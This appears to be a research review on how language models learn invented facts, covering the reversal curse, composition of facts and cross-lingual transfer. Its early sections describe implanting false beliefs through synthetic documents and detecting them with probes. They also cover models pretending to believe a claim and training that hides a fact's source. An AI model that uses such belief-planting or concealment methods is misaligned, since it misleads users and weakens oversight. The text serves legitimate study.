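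To test generality, they gave the models tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. To test robustness, they told each model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

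To examine the model's internal representations, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a standard probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. An adversarial probe was a stricter test because its training examples included other implanted claims, both true and false, so it could learn any trace that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from the rest.

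| Test | Prompt | Direct weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Model keeps the claim under challenge | Often gives it up | Rarely | Usually |
| Standard probe classes the claim as true | Usually | Less often | Usually |
| Adversarial probe detects the falsehood | Usually | Usually | Usually, but not for the most plausible events |

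Weight editing did poorly because it suits single associations, such as a country and its capital, and the researchers had to break each detailed story into many of these. The edited models often picked up one part of a story without the rest. Prompting did well until someone challenged the model. Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar weakness in a small Qwen model. With a false fact in its prompt, the model followed the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses followed it without citing the prompt as the source.

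The claims that training failed to instill were mostly the egregious ones, which contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. Training instilled false versions of recent events much more easily, along with technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

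This is encouraging for most fictional universes, since a model has no earlier knowledge of Tomas Reck to overcome. The closest match in these experiments is the set of false claims about events dated after the model's training data ended. The adversarial probe detected none of the claims in that group and missed three of the five about slightly earlier events. However, the fine-tuned models refused 20% of direct questions about the group because the events were too recent, and Slocum and colleagues left those refusals out of the score. A world set in the future could produce the same refusals, and counting them as ignorance would understate what the model had learned.

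A model can also do well on some of these tests by pretending to believe the claim. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* describes a small experiment with the claim that honey spoils quickly. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents scored between 48% and 78% on four measures from Wang and colleagues' earlier work. A model without this fine-tuning scored 100% on all four when it was told to pretend that the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues tried the same instruction and found that the pretence broke down when they also told the model to scrutinize its reasoning. In the honey experiment, the model kept pretending even when warned that it had been trained on something false. The wording of the challenge may explain the difference, so a single challenge prompt is a weak check.

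The check is even less reliable when a model has been trained to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, using documents about many different facts, each with its fact in that position. The share of answers in which the model relied on an unfamiliar fact as its own knowledge rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. They then rewarded the model for never mentioning where a fact came from, which raised the score further on several tests. But they warn that this may teach a model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes.

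### Labelling the corpus as false or fictional

Marking an invented world as fiction may not keep a model from mistaking it for fact. Slocum and colleagues tried something close to this by opening every document with a notice that its contents were false. The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them.

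Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the claim was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a large Qwen model on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four kinds.

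| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief also stayed high when the researchers put a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real Olympic champion, lowered belief to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the statement, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered it to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. Mayne and colleagues think that training favours solutions in which the claim is true. A model can learn to deny the claim, but further training tends to undo this.

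Labels that called the claims fictional, or gave them a low probability, also failed to prevent belief. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% with every such label tested. So writers can't rely on a notice at the top of each document to keep an invented world separate from the real one. If the separation matters, they should probably build the fiction into the sentences ("in the novel, Tomas Reck comes from Hollin"), although Mayne and colleagues tested this kind of wording only for denials. Language models do identify Harry Potter as a fictional character, perhaps because so much of their training text discusses the books as books.

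Because labels fail, a warning added for safety is unlikely to stop the model from learning the facts, which is partly convenient for an experiment on generalization. Teaching the facts through role-play is riskier. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. An experimenter who taught an invented world this way might find no sign of it in an ordinary test and wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

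### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model has taken in a fact, its answers about related matters should change too, and its answers about unrelated matters should not. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a test of this on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. A probe estimated the probability that each model gave to an implanted claim and to 20 statements that the claim should make more likely. The changes after training were:

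| Implanted claim | 3B: claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction every time, but it also changed some unrelated ones. The larger model left unrelated beliefs mostly alone but often failed to update the related ones. It is hard to know how large the changes should have been. For example, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which the discovery of a dwarf planet makes only slightly more likely. A world with explicit rules, such as PhantomWiki, avoids this difficulty because a program can list the exact consequences of a new fact about a family.

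Training on false claims also made models distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. In the larger model, the gap in average probability between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the false claims can't be the only cause.

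Other work has also found narrow effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects, but they had chosen tasks whose answers depended on the implanted claim. For example, a claim about baking temperature determines a setting in an oven's code, whereas documents about factory farming don't imply any particular action.

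Sutradhar and Roger measured whether teaching a model a false fact weakens its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, a side effect that matters especially for invented worlds. They asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained to take its facts from the prompt kept most of it.

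## Interpolation: a learned fact asked in new words, formats, languages and directions

Suppose a model trained on the island documents completes "Tomas Reck was born in" with "Hollin", as its training text did. A person who knew this fact could also use it to answer a direct question, fill in a list or write a sentence in another language, but a language model often can't. Which of these a model can do depends largely on how the experimenter wrote the training text.

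### From memorized biographies to answers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with bioS, their world of 100,000 generated biographies. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half the population, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on the same six questions about each person in the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them. Only an exact match counted as correct.

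When each person had one fixed biography, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Poor memorization can't explain this, because the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it also answered questions about the fine-tuning half almost perfectly. A model with 682 million weights that had read each biography 1,350 times still failed. Changing the biographies made far more difference:

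| Biographies of each person | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with new wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, shuffled differently | 70% |
| Five with new wording, shuffled differently | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the model just before each attribute in a biography and used probes to predict all six attributes. With one fixed biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word immediately before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked Meta to the details that came before it, such as Anya's birthday and university, and a question that gives only her name doesn't include those details.

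With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Only the name reliably comes before an attribute in all five versions, so the model had linked each attribute to the name. Another probe, which used the name alone, succeeded on the same versions of bioS in which the model could answer questions. The results for the fixed biography also fit this explanation, since the birth date directly follows the name there, and the model answered 33% of birth date questions correctly but did poorly on the other attributes.

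A model can learn to answer questions about invented people without seeing five biographies of each one. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A score for one group of invented people can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter wrote about another group.

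Mixing the questions into pretraining also helped. When the model was trained on everyone's biographies and questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one fixed biography. It first learned the answers from the questions, then memorized the biographies of the same people, and only later could answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. A question identifies a person only by name, so early practice with questions probably teaches the model to store attributes by name. However, questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about what a model learns from reading alone.

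### Facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

A model can also store a fact well and still fail to produce it when asked in a new wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated storage from retrieval using invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of a 410-million-weight model on the same 1,000 facts. One copy read the facts only as statements, while the other also read them as questions, dialogues, commands and labelled entries ("Capital of A: B"). They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y."

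| Test wording for the new facts | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
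| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals, so the gaps in the lower rows must come from the earlier training. That training helped even when its facts were wrong. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the earlier set with the wrong capital, average accuracy on the last two wordings was still 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements only. The model had learned how to respond to a kind of request, independently of any particular fact.

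The transfer was narrow, though. The wording in the last row differs from one of the five training forms only by an initial dash. Accuracy stayed low on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier forms.

Jang and colleagues confirmed that the facts were present in the model by changing its internal state just before the answer. When they replaced the state produced by the list wording with the one from the trained statement, accuracy on the list wording rose from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well.

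This failure differs from the one in bioS, where fine-tuning on questions could not make the model answer correctly about facts it had learned from a single biography. The sentence "The capital of X is Y" contains no birthday or university, so the model has little to link the capital to except the country. The problem is also smaller in models that can already answer in more ways. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.3% on the list wording without any help.

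### The reversal curse

In September 2023, two groups reported within days of each other that models can fail when a question reverses the order of a fact. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. Their best-known example came from GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In a test on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could identify a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers couldn't tell how often each fact had appeared in each direction in GPT-4's training text.

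Their main experiment therefore used invented celebrities. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Another group of 30 put the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model had these scores:

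| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because the model, given a description, assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. There was therefore no sign of a weak memory that a better prompt might bring out. The pattern was the same with smaller models, a Llama model and a larger dataset.

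In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in bioS. They asked models to name a person from their attributes, and accuracy was close to zero unless the training text already put the attributes before the name. Five varied biographies did not help if they all began with the name. Order also mattered within a single fact. A model could give a full birth date such as "October 2, 1996" but struggled to give the year alone, because the training text always put the month and day first.

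A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact determines its answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid inverse. On the island, "Tomas Reck was born in Hollin" does not give a unique answer to "Who was born in Hollin?", because many other people were born there too. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions each meant to fit only one person.

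### What it takes to reverse a fact

Next-token prediction trains a model to produce B after A, but never A after B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether this gap in training causes the failure. Its models were trained to restore hidden parts of each sentence, so they sometimes had to recover the name from the description. On the invented celebrities, accuracy in the reverse direction reached 86.4% with BERT, which reads text in both directions, and 45.0% with Gemma, which reads from left to right. Both scores fell to 0% when the name was never hidden.

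The successful models had probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, rather than as one fact they could use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Simple classifiers could not detect a distinctive step leading from one to the other, although this does not rule out a more complicated link. A good score on reversed questions is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the relation.

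A model may be able to learn the reverse of a fact without training on it directly. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added training sentences that appear to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." A model with 1 billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without these sentences.

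They also proved that the method works in a simplified model with one layer. For a name s and a relation r, this model scores all possible answers as

score = ½Wz_s + ½Wz_r

where z_s and z_r are lists of numbers representing the name and the relation, and W is a table of learned weights. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the weight from Alice to Bob. It leaves the weights from Bob to all the possible wives equal, so the model has no reason to choose Alice over anyone else. The added sentences force each name to have a strong weight to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits all the sentences, and in that table the weight from Bob to Alice is higher than the weights from Bob to the other wives.

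The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". A model that has read a lot of English may come close, but an invented relation with an unfamiliar name might not work as well. The added sentences also give the model practice in producing Alice's name, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that such practice is necessary.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

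In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash is better at reversing facts and drawing other inferences when it gets the facts in its prompt or through fine-tuning. For each dataset of invented facts, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the dataset and put all or a large part of it in another copy's prompt. They then compared the probabilities each copy gave to correct and incorrect answers.

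Besides Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, they used three built from nonsense words. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different introductions. Another had 69 syllogisms, which require combining two statements. The largest described 110 categories in 2,200 short articles, keeping the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

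| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weaker | Somewhat better |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better |
| Nonsense categories, reworded facts | Good | Slightly better |
| Nonsense categories, reversed facts | Above chance | Clearly better |
| Nonsense categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better |

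The near-zero score on celebrities is well below the 25% chance level for four possible names. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model preferred names that had ended training sentences, so its score reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the category dataset, where related facts could help. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are further evidence that eagles are birds. Testing reversal alone requires removing such clues, but a fictional world that keeps them may better show how a model learns from ordinary text.

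Lampinen and colleagues then narrowed the gap by having a language model expand the training text. The model rephrased and reversed individual sentences, and read each document alongside the rest of the dataset and wrote out what followed from it. Fine-tuning on the expanded text did about as well as putting the text in the prompt on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the categories. However, a correct answer no longer shows that the fine-tuned model can reverse a fact, because another model has already reversed it in the training text.

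The advantage of putting facts in the prompt also depends on the model and the task. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the prompt much less effective. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better on new examples from the training language, and the methods did equally well on examples from outside it. The findings don't contradict each other, because learning a grammar from many examples is a different task from reversing a fact that the text states once or a few times.

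### Memorizing first and learning the meaning later

The bioS results suggest that training should include many wordings of a fact from the start. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found that repetition in a single format can also work if the format is simple enough. They generated 100 invented pairs for each of five relations, such as people and their mothers. They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on each pair 20 times. Each pair was written as a name, a meaningless token and another name, with one token for each relation.

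After this stage, the model answered only 36% of ordinary questions and sentence completions correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained it once on 50 pairs from each relation, using a single meaningful wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy across ten new wordings rose to 76%, and it reached 91% when they used ten training wordings. For the relation between books and their authors, training eight times on one fact in one wording was enough for 76% accuracy.

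The second stage worked better when the model had memorized the pairs more thoroughly. With 50 author facts in that stage, accuracy on new wordings was 35% if the model had read the pairs three times and 98% if it had read them 20 times. A model that memorized the pairs without the meaningless token could not generalize.

This seems to conflict with bioS, where a model memorized biographies but could not use them. The format probably explains the difference. Wu and colleagues' model had to predict each answer from only a name and a token, so it could not tie the answer to a birthday or a university. It had also learned English and question answering in earlier training, so the second stage only had to connect the token to a relation the model already knew. The model's internal states for the token and the meaningful wordings did become more similar.

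The method helped much less with reversal. Even after training on reversed questions about some of the mothers, the model reached only 26% accuracy on questions about the others. It answered every reversed question correctly when the prompt included the original fact.

### Facts that cross languages

Wu and colleagues' model could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after learning the token's meaning in English. It had already been trained on text in many languages, so this result doesn't show how a model first comes to share facts between languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied that by training models with about 2 million weights from scratch on two invented languages.

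Each language was a set of sentence templates stating when and where people were born and died. The languages shared the names of people and cities but no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models scored over 99% on new wordings of a fact in the language they had read it in, but between 40% and 100% in the other language.

Facts crossed between languages when the model represented them in the same way in both. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score, the average of

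sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

where X and Y are the model's internal states for the same fact in each language, and sim measures how similar they are. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference to the internal state. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. It also predicted that accuracy early in training, using only facts from the training text.

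Two properties of the text made models more likely to keep the languages separate. One was how well a model could predict the answer from the language alone. If Madrid appears more often in one language, a model can improve its guesses by recognizing the language before it has learned about any individual. Blum and colleagues added the same number of new facts to two copies of a dataset. The additions made cities and years equally common in both languages in one copy, and less evenly spread in the other. Models trained on the balanced copy were more reliable at using facts learned in one language to answer questions in the other, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

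The other property was how easy the languages were to tell apart. Some models read the text letter by letter, which made the language harder to recognize than it was from whole words. These models transferred facts better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals. More sentence templates also helped, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

These invented languages are much simpler than real ones. They have no grammar of their own, and each city's name is spelled the same in all of them. Still, Blum and colleagues found a related pattern in four existing models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The more vocabulary a language shared with English, the more consistently the models answered factual questions in the two languages, with an average correlation of 0.69. Real languages with similar vocabularies often share a script and a history too,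 so this correlation can't isolate the cause as the invented languages can.

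## Composition: combining two facts learned apart

A model that can give Tomas Reck's birthplace in any wording still needs only one fact for each answer. The question about the birthplace of Oda Brill's husband needs two, and no training document puts them together. Researchers write such facts as triples, so that (e₁, r₁, e₂) means that the relation r₁ leads from the entity e₁ to the entity e₂. A two-hop test uses two facts that share an entity,

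(e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃),

and the query (e₁, r₁, r₂), whose correct answer is e₃. On the island, e₁ is Oda Brill, r₁ is "husband", e₂ is Tomas Reck, r₂ is "birthplace" and e₃ is Hollin. The query never names the bridge entity e₂, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer has to get from Oda to Tomas before it can get to Hollin.

A chain of thought lets the model write down Tomas's name before answering. Balesni and colleagues study whether models can combine the two facts without a chain of thought, because people can monitor a model's reasoning more easily if the model has to write it out.

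### Four kinds of two-hop question

Most experiments also train the model on some composed examples, meaning two-hop questions with their answers, to teach it what such questions require. Some facts therefore appear both alone and in composed examples, while others appear only alone. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) sort their test questions, none of which appeared in training, by which group each fact comes from. They label a fact I (for "in-distribution") if composed examples also used it, and O ("out-of-distribution") if it appeared only alone.

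| Type of question | First fact (the marriage) | Second fact (the birthplace) | Result in a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Also in composed examples | Also in composed examples | Succeeds after long training |
| OI | Only alone | Also in composed examples | Succeeds later still |
| IO | Also in composed examples | Only alone | Fails |
| OO | Only alone | Only alone | Fails |

Ye and colleagues got these results from small models they trained from scratch on symbols standing for entities and relations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry. A model could combine two facts when the first, a marriage, had appeared in training only on its own, but not when this was true of the second, a birthplace.

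Ye and colleagues also kept certain facts out of the second step of every composed example, while still allowing them in the first. The model then failed new questions that needed those facts in the second step, but did as well as before on other questions. Practice using a fact in the first step evidently doesn't prepare a model to use it in the second.

### Two invented facts in separate documents

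Balesni and colleagues ran the hardest version of the test, OO, on existing models. They invented 693 triplets, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once directly. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Every question came in 30 wordings, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-and-answer pairs. The 450 triplets were meant to teach the models to combine two facts, and the two-hop questions about the other 243 tested whether they could.

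The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but their accuracy stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy can miss a weak ability, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the correct cities. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability they gave to cities shuffled at random among the questions. The models had learned both facts and seen many examples of combining such facts, but they did not use the marriage to infer the birthplace.

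One possible cause is the order of the layers in which a model stores its facts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. If the layers that store Hay's birthplace come before those that store Russ's marriage, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it finds Hay. But if the model stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50%, so a random order can't be the whole explanation.

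Balesni and colleagues tested the idea directly by training Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The loss on the correct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. In another experiment, they added a training signal that pushed layer 10 to represent the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for training questions but not for new ones.

### When existing models do combine facts

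Llama did better when a triplet's two facts appeared in the same training document. It could then answer some of the held-out questions directly. Putting unrelated details about the same couple between the two facts made little difference, but putting facts about other couples there hurt performance more. With ten other triplets in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the probabilities of the correct answers were still better than random.

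This is limited evidence of composition. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and Showing appear in one document, the model can learn to predict Showing from Russ directly, without going through Hay. To test composition, a researcher therefore has to keep the two facts in separate documents and keep the combined answer out of the text.

Llama could also answer some questions when its prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated triplets. This task is easier because the model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights, but it isn't trivial. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test made of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Among models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers, the standard type of language model, beat the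 33.3% chance level, scoring about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

The most informative success combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. After fine-tuning on these facts alone, Llama had to answer questions such as who created her favourite language, which also requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. It recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented.

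Nadia is invented, so the model must have combined the facts. But it did so for fewer than a third of the questions it could have answered given the real facts it knew. In all 17 datasets, the invented fact came first and the real fact second, so the experiment does not fully support Balesni and colleagues' conclusion that models can compose two facts as long as one is real. The asymmetry Ye and colleagues found suggests the opposite order would be much harder.

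### False successes and false failures

Balesni and colleagues conclude from these results that a correct answer about real entities may be a spurious success, because the training text may have stated the combined answer or put both facts in one document. They also warn that a wrong answer about invented entities may be a spurious failure caused by the fine-tuning procedure.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tried to avoid both problems by combining real facts in ways that people are unlikely to write about. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Greenblatt chose question types on which a model would score below 5% by always giving the most common answer.

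Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance with four hops. The prompts for Gemini and Opus 4 included the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more text to process before it answers. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

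Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. Even so, the two-hop scores are far too high to be explained by guessing. A researcher who had tested only pairs of invented facts would have badly underestimated how well these models can combine facts from pretraining.

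### Composed text about some people but not others

If brief fine-tuning is the problem, teaching the invented facts during pretraining should help. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by extending the bioS design. They generated 100,000 people with five reworded biographies each, and gave every person one friend and one enemy. This allows questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

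They then divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The pretraining text included biographies of everyone, but composed passages about only the exposed group. Everyone's friends and enemies came from their own group, so no held-out person served as a bridge in the composed text. After pretraining a model with 124 million weights, the researchers fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out group.

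They compared nine ways of writing the additional text, using ordinary sentences, bare triples or both. Some versions named the bridge person and others left the name out. These are five of the nine, with accuracy as a share of 1:

| Additional text about exposed people | Exposed: one-hop | Exposed: two-hop | Held-out: one-hop | Held-out: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
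| Composed sentences, bridge named | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Composed sentences, bridge unnamed | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Composed triples, bridge unnamed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Composed sentences and triples, named and unnamed | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Composed text raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 0.76 for the exposed people but did not raise it for the held-out people. In some rows, the model had partly forgotten the held-out people's single facts, which could explain some of its failures, but not those in the first row, where recall was 97%. When Karmim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama-style model, composed triples with an unnamed bridge left one-hop accuracy for held-out people at 0.99, but two-hop accuracy was still 0.01.

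The score of 0.76 is weaker evidence that the model can compose facts than the 0.01 is that it can't. A passage that gives the birth date of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend already contains the answer to a two-hop question. The model may have learned such answers as separate facts about Zinedine, in which case the test measures interpolation. Accuracy on three-hop questions was only 0.01 to 0.02 even for exposed people, so the model had not learned a general method of following one relation after another. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the composed text taught associations with particular people instead of a reusable rule.

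Naming the bridge person did not help by itself, although it puts the two facts side by side, much as Balesni and colleagues' combined documents did. The results may differ because Karmim and colleagues' model was far smaller and had no earlier training on ordinary text. When the pretraining text contained only biographies, enlarging the model to 774 million weights made no difference to the results for held-out people. Karmim and colleagues did not try other forms of training, such as reinforcement learning.

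### Why the second fact is harder to reach

Much of this work builds on an explanation from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They generated a random network of 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, and kept 5% of the facts out of any training example that combined two facts. In one main experiment, they trained an eight-layer model on all the single facts and on about 273,600 combined examples built from the other 38,000 facts, or 7.2 examples per fact.

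After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training data, but its best accuracy so far on new II questions was 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking". Accuracy on OO questions was still zero after 2 million steps.

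Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. To memorize everything, it must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 composed answers, a total of 313,600 items. To combine facts, it must store the single facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that come second in a composed example, a total of at most 80,000 items. The model learns to memorize more quickly, but training gradually favours the solution that stores fewer items, partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that keeps a model's weights small.

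If this account is right, more composed examples per fact should speed up generalization, and they did. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. Enlarging the whole world at a fixed ratio of examples to facts did not have this effect.

The same count helps explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their 450 complete triplets contain 900 single facts and 450 composed answers, so memorizing them means storing 1,350 items. Combining facts also requires 1,350 items, the 900 single facts and second copies of 450 birthplaces, so composition saves no storage. This calculation is rough, especially for a model that already stores many facts, but Balesni and colleagues also list their low ratio of composed to single facts as a possible cause of the failure.

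To find out where the steps take place, Wang and colleagues altered the model's internal states one at a time and observed which changes affected the answer. By layer 5, the model had found the bridge entity, and the layers above combined it with the second relation to find the answer. A fact can therefore serve as the second step only if the upper layers can retrieve it. When a fact appears in training only on its own, one copy in the lower layers is enough to predict it, and nothing in training favors storing a second copy in the upper layers.

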